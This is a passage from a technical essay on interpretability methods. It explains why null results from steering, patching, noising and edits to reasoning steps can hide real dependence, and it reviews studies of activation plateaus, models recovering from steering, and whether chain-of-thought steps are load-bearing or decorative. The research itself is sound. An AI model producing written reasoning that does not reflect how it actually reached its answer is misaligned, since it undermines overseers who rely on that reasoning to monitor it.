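A researcher subtracts a disturbance from A on a French text. The table shows what remains after one cleaning layer and after two in a row, next to the output of a model that never reads A.

| Disturbance | Value of A | After one layer | After two layers | Output if nothing reads A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
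| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who stops at 0.2 gets the same null result whether or not the model uses A. In this example, ablating A completely would show whether the model uses it, so stability is mostly a problem for gentler interventions such as steering, weak noise and patches between similar prompts.

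The direction of the change also matters. Raising A from 1 to 3 has no effect, because the cleaning layer maps every value above 0.7 to 1. The curve is flat however large the increase, even though the model depends on A.

A curve that eventually rises is proof of use only if it rises within the range of values that the component takes on real text. Some curves, like the roughly linear responses of the counterweight heads, have no flat part. For these curves, a null result at a small dose means only that the experiment was too imprecise to detect a small effect.

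### Activation plateaus

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took GPT-2 small's residual stream after the first layer, at the last token of short web texts, and rotated it towards random vectors while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, after which the change grew. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

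They conceded that there might be a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on unnatural activations. But Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that plateaus were also weaker around more realistic imitations of real activations. They built these with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few active directions from a large learned set. Even imitations that copied some of the relationships among these directions had weaker plateaus than real activations.

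In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) blended the activations from two prompts after the first layer, in proportions from 0 to 1. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As the share of the second activation rose, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped, and then stayed close to that of the second. They call the areas on either side of such a jump stable regions.

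They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. Untrained models had almost straight curves, so the architecture alone doesn't produce stable regions.

*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) attributes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. Freezing the MLP outputs during the blending removed the plateaus entirely, while freezing the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus were flatter when more layers separated the change from the measurement, much as the second cleaning layer sharpens the response in the table.

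These last two experiments measured distances relative to the distance between the two prompts' outputs, so a flat curve has two possible explanations. The MLPs may correct the disturbance by shrinking small differences, or they may correct nothing and enlarge the difference between the two prompts so much that small differences look tiny beside it.

### Testing for error correction

Theory gives a reason to expect networks to correct disturbances. Many researchers think that language models represent more features than their residual stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature produces a faint false signal along others. A network using such features needs to suppress the false signals while letting real ones through. It should therefore be more sensitive to a disturbance along one feature's direction than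 to a disturbance of the same size spread over several.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2, at the last token of 30 five-token web texts, using

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d

where a is the original activation, α the angle and d a vector of length 1 perpendicular to a. The rotated activation is exactly as long as the original, so any effect must come from its direction. They then measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over the 30 texts.

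They compared six kinds of direction, three of which were candidates for real features. Contrastive directions are built like ordinary steering vectors, from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". MELBO directions come from a search for vectors with the largest downstream effect. The third kind comes from a sparse autoencoder. The controls were random directions, average differences between randomly paired activations, and principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

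For each pair of directions, they found the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the response passed a threshold. The threshold was half the largest response that the weaker of the two directions ever produced. They did this for both pure directions and for mixtures of the two, then fitted an exponent p to

(s · cos φ / s₁)ᵖ + (s · sin φ / s₂)ᵖ = 1

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sines of the angles at which the pure directions break the plateau, s is the sine for the mixture, and φ sets the proportions of the mixture. If p is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau as easily as a pure direction, once each direction's own sensitivity is taken into account. If p is above 2, the mixture has to go further. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives

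s / s₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is 1 when p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |

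The exponent was above 2 for all three kinds of candidate and close to 2 for all three controls. For contrastive directions, the result held in five other models and with different layers, kinds of text and ways of measuring the response. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2 as the researchers turned the contrastive directions towards random ones.

The effect is small, however. At the contrastive median exponent of 2.30, the sine for an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than for a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the true exponent may be higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, but it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 for moderately misaligned directions.

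An exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They also say that plateaus may have a different cause, such as a general tendency of the network to pull unusual activations back towards normal ones.

Whatever causes this stability, a small perturbation in a random direction can leave the output unchanged even when applied to a component the model relies on heavily. Similarly, if weak steering has no effect, that does not show that the model ignores the concept, because the activation may still be on its plateau.

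### Fading across layers

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a vector for a concept, such as "Dust" or "betrayal", to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the stream with its state in an ordinary run. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, moved back towards 1 over the following layers. They concluded that the network actively weakens the disturbance.

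The cosine alone doesn't support this conclusion. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The cosine with the undisturbed stream is

10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.894

Now let later layers ignore the disturbance completely and add 40 units in the stream's original direction, in both runs. The cosine rises to

50 / √(50² + 5²) = 0.995

even though the disturbance is as long as before. This is dilution. It can still produce a null result, because the model rescales the stream before the unembedding and the disturbance is now a smaller share of it. But no component has corrected anything.

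One way to look for dilution is to compare the two runs both before and after a layer's output joins the stream, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) does in small attention-only models. Hahami and colleagues used another, which was to take the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed streams and measure its length along the injected direction. This quantity decayed exponentially, which dilution cannot explain. The stream is a running sum, so

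difference at a later layer = injected vector + changes in what the layers in between write

The length along the injected direction can shrink only if some of those changes point against the injected vector, so later components must have removed part of it. But they may also have written new differences in other directions, so the shrinkage doesn't show that the whole stream recovered.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers often remove part of what the previous layer added, even when nobody disturbs the model. In five of seven model families, the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the stream tend to oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern develops during pretraining. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion, so the opposition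 is a response to that contribution. GPT-2 has plateaus but lacks this pattern, so plateaus don't depend on it.

Information about a disturbance can survive even if the disturbance fades. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added a vector four times as long as a typical activation to one of nine sentences, at the first layer of OLMo 3 32B. At layer 24, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt could tell which sentence it was 99.1% of the time. The model itself gave the right answer 89.6% of the time when asked. (In the untrained network the probe managed 37.2%, compared with 11.1% for guessing, so training isn't necessary for some trace to spread.)

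Whether a disturbance seems to vanish can also depend on what the model is asked. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama whether it had detected an injected thought. The injections shifted its answer no more than its answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, to within a few hundredths of a logit. But when the model was asked which of ten sentences contained the injection, it was right up to 88% of the time.

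### The thermostat problem

The response-curve test can fail when a later layer corrects a disturbance in proportion to its size. If the layer removes everything a researcher adds, the output stays flat for every disturbance the layer can handle, so increasing the size within that range reveals no threshold.

Philosophers and statisticians know this difficulty from the example of a thermostat. A good thermostat runs the furnace harder when it is cold outside, so the indoor temperature stays the same. The indoor temperature is therefore not correlated with either the weather or the furnace, although both affect it. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) calls this "Friedman's Thermostat" and traces it to Friedman's analogy with a central bank's control of the money supply.

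The example violates causal faithfulness, an assumption behind many methods of inferring causes from data. Roughly, faithfulness means that if one variable causes another, the two are correlated. According to Weinberger's *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), the standard defence of this assumption is that two effects cancel only if their strengths match exactly, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. But a thermostat produces this match by continually adjusting the furnace. Weinberger expects such systems to be widespread, and Andersen's *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* (2013) makes a similar argument about evolved systems.

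Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, works through a simple controller:

rate of change of O = k · (R − P)

P = O + D

P is the quantity under control, R its target, D the disturbance and O the controller's output. Suppose the target is 0 and D suddenly jumps from 0 to 5. P jumps to 5 as well, and then

P = 5 · e^(−kt)

while O moves towards −5. With k = 100 and time in seconds, P is down to 0.03 after a twentieth of a second. In Kennaway's simulation with a slowly varying disturbance, the correlation of P was 0.043 with D and 0.002 with O, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet D and O are the only things that determine P.

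Faithfulness concerns correlations in passively collected data, whereas interpretability researchers intervene. But intervening on the disturbance doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher who cooled the air outside the house would still see no change indoors.

The closest parallel among the circuits described earlier is the cancelled component, where C subtracts whatever A adds. A forward pass has no feedback loops, but successive layers can correct a deviation step by step, as a thermostat does over time. Suppose each layer reads the stream and removes 20% of its deviation from normal along some direction. A disturbance of 5 shrinks to 4, then 3.2, and after ten layers to 0.54. Hahami and colleagues measured this kind of exponential decay, though other mechanisms could also produce it.

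Such a correction doesn't remove the whole disturbance. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* points out that the feedback loop of a simple governor, a device that steadies an engine's speed, cannot hold its target exactly. If a controller's output is proportional to the error, so that O = −kP, the quantity settles at D / (1 + k). With k = 9, a tenth of the disturbance remains. A precise enough experiment would detect this, but a small one would show no effect. *When Dependence Disappears* makes the same point about nonlinear systems that converge on a set of preferred states, where the remaining dependence can be too weak to detect in a finite sample.

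Kennaway describes the Test for the Controlled Variable, a procedure for finding a hidden controller. The experimenter disturbs a quantity through a route that ought to affect it. If the quantity moves much less than expected, the experimenter looks for something else that moves in the opposite direction. The disturbance must be moderate so that it doesn't overwhelm the controller, whereas finding a threshold requires large disturbances. The test suits neural networks well because researchers can record every component's output and see which ones counteract the disturbance.

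### Disabling the corrector

Once researchers have a candidate for the corrector, they can hold it fixed, as in the cancelled circuit. While the corrector can respond, the disturbance should leave the output unchanged whether the network is correcting it or the disturbed component is idle. With the corrector fixed, the disturbance should change the output if the network had been correcting it, but should still have no effect if the disturbed component is idle.

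The table uses invented logit differences. In the second row, the researcher holds the corrector at its value from the undisturbed run.

| | No disturbance | Disturbance | Effect of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector free to respond | 3.5 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Corrector held fixed | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |

The drop of 1.5 shows that the disturbed component has a route to the output and that the corrector was offsetting most of its effect. Zeroing the corrector is a less clean test because doing so may change the output even without a disturbance. The researcher then has to compare the disturbance's effect in each row, not just the final outputs.

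Disabling a component may also make a network more fragile in general. A useful control is to disable other components of similar importance and check that the disturbance does less damage than it does with the original component disabled. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the MLPs of GPT-2 Large and showed that plateaus depend on the MLPs' responses, but freezing every MLP stops much more than correction.

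If the second row also shows no effect, the component may be idle, but there may equally be another corrector that nobody has found.

### Recovery from steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied whole responses and disabled components that might correct a disturbance. They asked models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every token. They set the steering strength so that first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100 when scored by another language model.

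Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off a steered answer and started again. In one case it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The model made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. Four smaller models improved in this way in less than 1% of their steered responses. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering.

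To look for the cause, McKenzie and colleagues picked 26 sparse-autoencoder features whose activity differed between responses that matched their question and those that didn't. Setting all 26 to zero cut the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. First attempts were about as good as before, so the ablation had not just changed how badly steering disrupted the model. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce recoveries, and the targeted ablation also worked on 20 new prompts.

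This is better evidence of correction than a good final answer, which could also result from steering that was too weak. But three quarters of the restarts still occurred after the ablation, so these features are at most part of the mechanism. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim to have isolated a circuit that monitors the model's own state.

In a further experiment, the same model received the off-topic openings with steering switched off. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. These results suggest that reading off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not sense the steering itself. Kennaway's thermostat similarly senses only its own temperature, and responds in the same way to a nearby candle, a crowd of people or warm weather.

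Staying on topic after a restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. The researchers had the steered model continue from different openings and scored only the continuation. The average score was 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the model's corrected text, and 54.5 after the corrected text itself. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, internal mechanisms that counteract the steering, or both.

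Recovery was also most common slightly below the calibrated steering strength. Stronger steering made the text degenerate into repetition, as expected if it overwhelmed the corrector. A researcher who judged only the end of each response would underestimate steering's effect on those that recovered. But at 3.8%, explicit recovery is too rare to explain a null result across a set of prompts, and the study did not measure how often models return to the topic without saying so in the text.

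## Written reasoning steps: ignored, corrected or followed

Llama-3.3-70B sometimes wrote that it had made a mistake and corrected its steered answer. A chain of thought is the series of steps that a model writes before it answers, and researchers can intervene on a written step as they can on any other component. A step is load-bearing if its stated content causally affects the answer.

### Truncation and added mistakes

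Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran two early tests of this kind on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. In the first, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the assistant continued from there.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The assistant correctly concluded that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the altered step gave 20% in place of 24%, the assistant followed the mistake and calculated 6%. This was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%.

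The table gives results for four of the eight sets of questions. The first two columns show roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Answer changed, truncation | Answer changed, mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
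| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On the science questions, the assistant hardly needed to reason, and interfering with its reasoning had little effect. More surprisingly, its reasoning on the logic questions often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so a reasoning step can affect the answer without being useful.

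Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after reaching its conclusion, but an unchanged answer has other possible explanations.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

Suppose the line "7 × 8 = 56", again changed to "7 × 8 = 54", belongs to a question about 7 boxes of 8 pens and 4 loose pens. If the model continues with "56 + 4 = 60", at least four explanations fit:

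- The model ignored the line, perhaps because it had settled on 60 before writing anything.
- It read the line, detected the error and used 56 instead.
- Another line also gave the number of boxed pens as 56, and the model used that one.
- It went back to the question and multiplied 7 by 8 again.

In the last case, the model doesn't use the line if it always recomputes. If it recomputes only when the line is missing or looks wrong, it uses the question as a backup.

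*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes silent error correction, in which a model corrects a written mistake without mentioning it, and treats this as evidence that the answer came from computation beyond the written steps. That is a fair conclusion about the correction, but the model may still have used the mistaken line to make it.

The design of the test affects which of these routes the model can still take. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) scored reasoning steps in three ways while developing a method for training models to rely on those steps. They replaced a step with an irrelevant fact and let the model rewrite everything after it, made the same replacement but kept the later steps, or deleted the step and everything after it. Each score is the drop in the log-probability of the original answer. The table shows some results from before the training.

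| Model and task | Step replaced, rest rewritten | Step replaced, rest kept | Step and rest deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 1.04 | 2.05 | 2.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA (yes-or-no facts) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing a step and letting the model continue makes the original answer 1.8 times less likely, while deleting that step and all later ones makes it 32 times less likely. The larger figure measures the effect of removing many steps at once, so it is weak evidence about any single step. Small figures are also ambiguous, because steps left in place may still contain the right numbers, and a model that rewrites them can recover. Swaroop and colleagues discarded scores below 0.5 from their training data because in those cases the model typically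 ignored the replacement or corrected itself.

### Three outcomes

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to sort these cases by what the model writes next. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Some edits changed a number or an operation. Others asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, drew a misleading analogy or contradicted a fact.

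In one of Jia and Mu's examples, a woman with 5 apples buys 3 more, but an altered reasoning step says she buys 7 and has 12. The model can *ignore* the step and write that she has 8 apples. It can *correct* the step by pointing out that the problem says 3. Or it can *follow* the step and answer 12. They classified 21,238 continuations, using another language model to judge the unclear ones.

| Tasks | Accuracy before edits | Ignored | Corrected | Followed |
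|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong, but it still has some errors. Two annotators relabelled a sample of "followed" cases and agreed with the label on every GSM8K and MMLU case, but on only 60% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases. The other 40% had correct answers that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. In a small random sample, the annotators labelled 0% of GSM8K cases, 15% of MMLU cases and 24% of BIG-Bench Hard cases as followed, so the order of the three stays the same.

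A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model used the altered content, because on hard questions almost any disturbance might cause an error. Jia and Mu checked whether words and numbers found only in the altered step reappeared in the continuation. These reappeared more often when the answer was wrong, but on BIG-Bench Hard the shares were just 1.7% for wrong answers and 0.8% for correct ones. Replacing the step with a correct paraphrase would be a useful control, since any errors that followed could not come from a false statement.

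### Ignored or corrected?

The boundary between ignoring and correcting is much less reliable. Jia and Mu had the judge reclassify the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, using each of four versions of its instructions. The share labelled "ignored" was 4.0% with one version and 89.2% with another.

Most of the difficulty in classifying responses comes from cases where the model doesn't comment on the altered step. In one, the altered step gave the value of "not(True)" as true. The model then evaluated "not(True) and False" correctly, using the right value for "not(True)" without mentioning the error. This is an implicit correction under the original instructions but counts as ignoring under a stricter version, since nothing in the text shows that the model noticed the error.

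The human annotators, who followed the stricter rule, agreed with each other on 97.4% of 500 continuations. They changed the label from "corrected" to "ignored" for 86 of the 119 continuations originally labeled "corrected". Their agreement shows that people can apply the rule consistently, but not that the model never processed the false claim, because a model can produce exactly the same text whether it silently corrects the claim or doesn't use it.

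Researchers cannot resolve this by looking inside the model if they need the same labels to interpret what they find. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict the three outcomes from Gemma's activations. On the same activations, accuracy was 99.9% with labels from a simple keyword rule, which partly reflected the type of edit, and 75.0% with labels from the judge.

The size of the error doesn't help much either. When a disturbance is made inside the activations, a threshold can reveal that later layers had been absorbing smaller disturbances. But in multistep arithmetic, Gemma gave a wrong answer in 68.1% of cases when the edit added 1 to a number and in 66.4% when it doubled the number. On GSM8K the figures were 6.1% and 5.9%. An arithmetic step is wrong whether the error is small or large, so a researcher cannot expect the response to vary smoothly with the error's size.

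### Testing a step in two contexts

A better approach is to weaken the other sources of the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) do this in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* with their True-Thinking Score. They record y*, the model's answer after its full chain of thought. To test a step, they stop the model immediately after it, add the words "The final result is", and measure the probability of y*. They do this with the step intact and with small random changes to its numbers. Then they repeat the comparison after altering the numbers in all the earlier steps.

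necessity = P(y* | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(y* | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ · (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

The absolute values matter because a step that leads the model away from y* also influences it. Suppose a model calculates that there are 60 pens, then writes a check that also gives 60. The probabilities of the answer 60 might be as follows (the numbers are invented).

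| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Altering the check alone has almost no effect because the original calculation is still there. When the calculation is wrong, the model relies on the check. Averaging the two effects gives a score of ½ · (0.01 + 0.60) = 0.305, so the test detects a redundant step that an ordinary corruption test would miss.

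These two comparisons closely resemble noising and denoising, so for y = max(A, B) the necessity of A is 0 and its sufficiency is 1. Like noising and denoising, they both miss A when y = (A or B) and G. If steps A and B contain the same number and the answer also needs a number that only step G contains, A scores zero on both comparisons, although the model may use it.

### How many steps score near zero

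Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the steps written by the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had an average score of about 0.03, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3.

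Pruning is a separate check because it removes many low-scoring steps together. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when Zhao and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They then trained the smaller Nemotron3-Nano-30B on pruned chains. Its reasoning on MATH fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while accuracy stayed at 88%. This is good evidence that the model can do without much of the text, but weaker evidence that it made no use of the text when it was there.

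"Decorative" suggests the stronger claim. One reason to doubt that claim is that the score comes from making the model answer right after the step being tested. At the start of a hard problem, the model may then give y* almost no probability whether the first step is right or wrong. Because of this floor effect, the step would score near zero even if every later step built on it. Zhao and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which the floor effect would explain, though later steps could also matter more. In the terms used for model components, the score measures a step's immediate effect and leaves out its effect through later steps.

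The question also stays intact, so a step will score low if the model recomputes the answer from the question, whether it always does this or only when the numbers look wrong. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss some causal pathways, and they describe it as a probe that picks out representative steps, not a definitive test.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) faces a similar objection to its use of the word "decorative". It removes steps and counts how often the answer changes, and it concedes that a model reasoning along several redundant routes at once would also look decorative. It replies that the models it classifies as decorative would need an implausible number of such routes. The model MiniMax needed 37% of its steps, which the paper takes to imply about three interchangeable routes, while DeepSeek-R1 needed 91% on GSM8K, implying about one. The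 implied number for the decorative models would be far higher.

This reply works only if redundancy lowers the share of necessary steps gradually. With y = max(A, B), a single spare copy makes both steps unnecessary, so the share falls to zero instead of one half. Two complete routes could therefore produce the result the paper considers implausible.

Redundancy can also appear after the edit. *Thought Branches* (2025) removed sentences and had models regenerate the rest of their reasoning. Similar content sometimes reappeared, so the paper kept resampling until that content was gone. Critical planning statements were hard to eliminate but had large effects once they were fully absent. A researcher who deleted such a statement only once might find no effect because the model had written its content again.

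### Making a model use a step

An ignored step need not be causally idle in the strict sense, because a change elsewhere might make its content matter. Zhao and colleagues tested this by steering the model. They subtracted the average activation of low-scoring steps from that of high-scoring steps, then added the resulting vector to the tokens of altered steps that had not changed the answer. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, steering at the most effective layer turned 55.0% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 4.0% for a random vector of the same length.

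Steering increased attention to these steps by an average of 193% across the layers. This suggests that the altered numbers were still available and the model had mostly not been attending to them. But any wrong answer counted as a success, even if it wasn't the one the altered numbers implied. Some of the effect could therefore come from the steering vector damaging the model in a way that a random vector does not.

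Steering in the opposite direction helped the model disregard harmful steps, but the evidence for this is less clear. It corrected 55.7% of the wrong answers on the same problems, compared with 26.9% for a random vector. On AIME, the chosen direction corrected 91.2% of another model's wrong answers, but random vectors corrected 76.5%, so much of that recovery evidently doesn't require a special direction.

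Jia and Mu had less success when they steered along a probe's direction. None of 726 attempts made Gemma follow an error it previously ignored, even at the greatest steering strength. They used a different direction, model and set of tasks from the other study, so this null result does not contradict it. The result also does not show that the outcome is fixed, since another intervention might have worked.

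### Patching a stated step

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, predicted the exact answer each intervention should produce. Their prompts contained facts about invented names, in the form "The r of X is Y", and a question that required two to six lookups. The model wrote the result of each lookup as a numbered step. Because the names were invented, the model could not have memorised the answers.

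For each step, the researchers changed one fact in a second prompt so that this lookup led to a different name. They recorded the model's activations while it wrote that name, then inserted them at the tokens of the original step, without changing the original prompt or the written words. If the model used the step's internal representation, its final answer should follow from the other name.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer |
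|---|---|
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt (positive control) | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Change the name in the written step | 88.2% |

Getting the predicted answer is much stronger evidence of use than getting some other wrong answer, because general damage would rarely produce that particular name. In the positive control, patching the original fact succeeded in 83% of cases, so the 76.9% rate for stated steps is close to the most that this method could be expected to achieve.

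Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the answers depend on the written steps. On the same items, 111 answers changed as predicted only when they edited the text, and 14 only when they patched. But patching could miss some real effects. It leaves the first layers at the step's position unchanged, so heads there can still copy the original name, whereas a text edit changes every layer. The researchers also had to cut some patches short when the two names had different numbers of tokens. Even the positive control fell below the text-editing rate, so the gap of about 11 points doesn't show that 11% of steps are unused.

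### Edits that come too late

The effect of patching depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen3-4B, the rate was 78.3% at layer 4 and 76.9% at layer 8, but the effect had disappeared by layer 20 of 36. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28. A researcher who had patched only layer 20 would have found no effect and might have called the steps decorative.

The patch at layer 20 comes too late. When the model writes the next step, heads in layers up to 20 still read the original name, and only later heads read the new one. If none of those later heads uses the name, the patch changes nothing.

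So a null result at layer 20 concerns only what later layers use from that position. Finding out whether the model used the step at all requires patching at several depths, including early ones. But as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge, activations near the first layer mostly represent the token's identity, so patching them is almost the same as editing the word.

An edit to the text can come too late even if the model has not yet repeated a step's result. In *Thought Branches*, a hint in the prompt gradually influenced the reasoning, even when the model never mentioned it, and some of this influence persisted after the hint was removed. Deleting the hint partway through the reasoning would therefore make it seem less important than it had been.

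The position of an error also mattered in Jia and Mu's experiment. Gemma followed 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through the reasoning, 27.4% of those in the middle and 22.5% of those three quarters of the way through. An early error has more later steps to affect, so this decline doesn't show that late steps are inherently less important.

### Steps near the end of a chain

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, published in February, looked for the point at which further steps stop mattering. They corrupted one step, deleted the rest and measured how much the model's margin for the right answer fell, as a percentage of the margin with the full chain:

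loss = 100 · (margin with full chain − margin after corruption) / |margin with full chain|

Ye and colleagues report that the loss usually peaks 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little, but individual results vary. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with 16 steps, the peak came at step 11 for Gemma-2-9B and at the last step for the other two models. They also point out that a low loss may mean either that the model doesn't rely on the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough.

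Gemma's loss on PrOntoQA was −52.5%, so corrupting and shortening the reasoning made the model favour the right answer more strongly. Its accuracy was 99%. Ye and colleagues call this post-hoc rationalization, but the original reasoning greatly reduced the margin in favour of the right answer, so this is not a null result. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small also work against the right answer.

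In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after each reasoning step to measure how much probability the model already gave to the right answer. They treated a probability above 0.3 as a commitment. Across nine models, the commitment and the written answer often did not match, and 58.0% of the detected mismatches were steps that hardly changed the probability, typically after it had settled.

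An early commitment doesn't prove that later steps are unused, so Li and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the text of one such step with text of the same length from another problem, kept the rest of the chain, and asked for an answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. It fell by 2.0 points when they replaced a neighbouring step instead, and by 2.1 points when they replaced a random step.

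The difference is in the expected direction but small. Replacing almost any one step did little harm, probably because the other steps contained enough information. The average is also small because it combines opposite effects. Replacing the step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on a task about tracking objects that change hands and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA. Li and colleagues say that models actively ignore these steps, but the PrOntoQA result shows that this can't be true everywhere.

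The effect of cutting the reasoning short at these steps again depended on the task. On a logical deduction task, accuracy was 8.0 points higher than when the reasoning was cut at a neighbouring step. The difference was negligible on MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). Late text may well be padding when the answer is simple and settled early, but the same detector does not reliably identify padding when the model still has calculations to finish.

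Some late steps may also be checks. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, just as a head that responds only to code does nothing on prose. A fair test therefore needs a reasoning chain that contains a mistake. Zhao and colleagues introduced mistakes by altering earlier numbers and found that models sometimes ignored a correct check and gave the wrong answer. Steering recovered at most about 51% of those cases.

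### Do harder tasks make steps more load-bearing?

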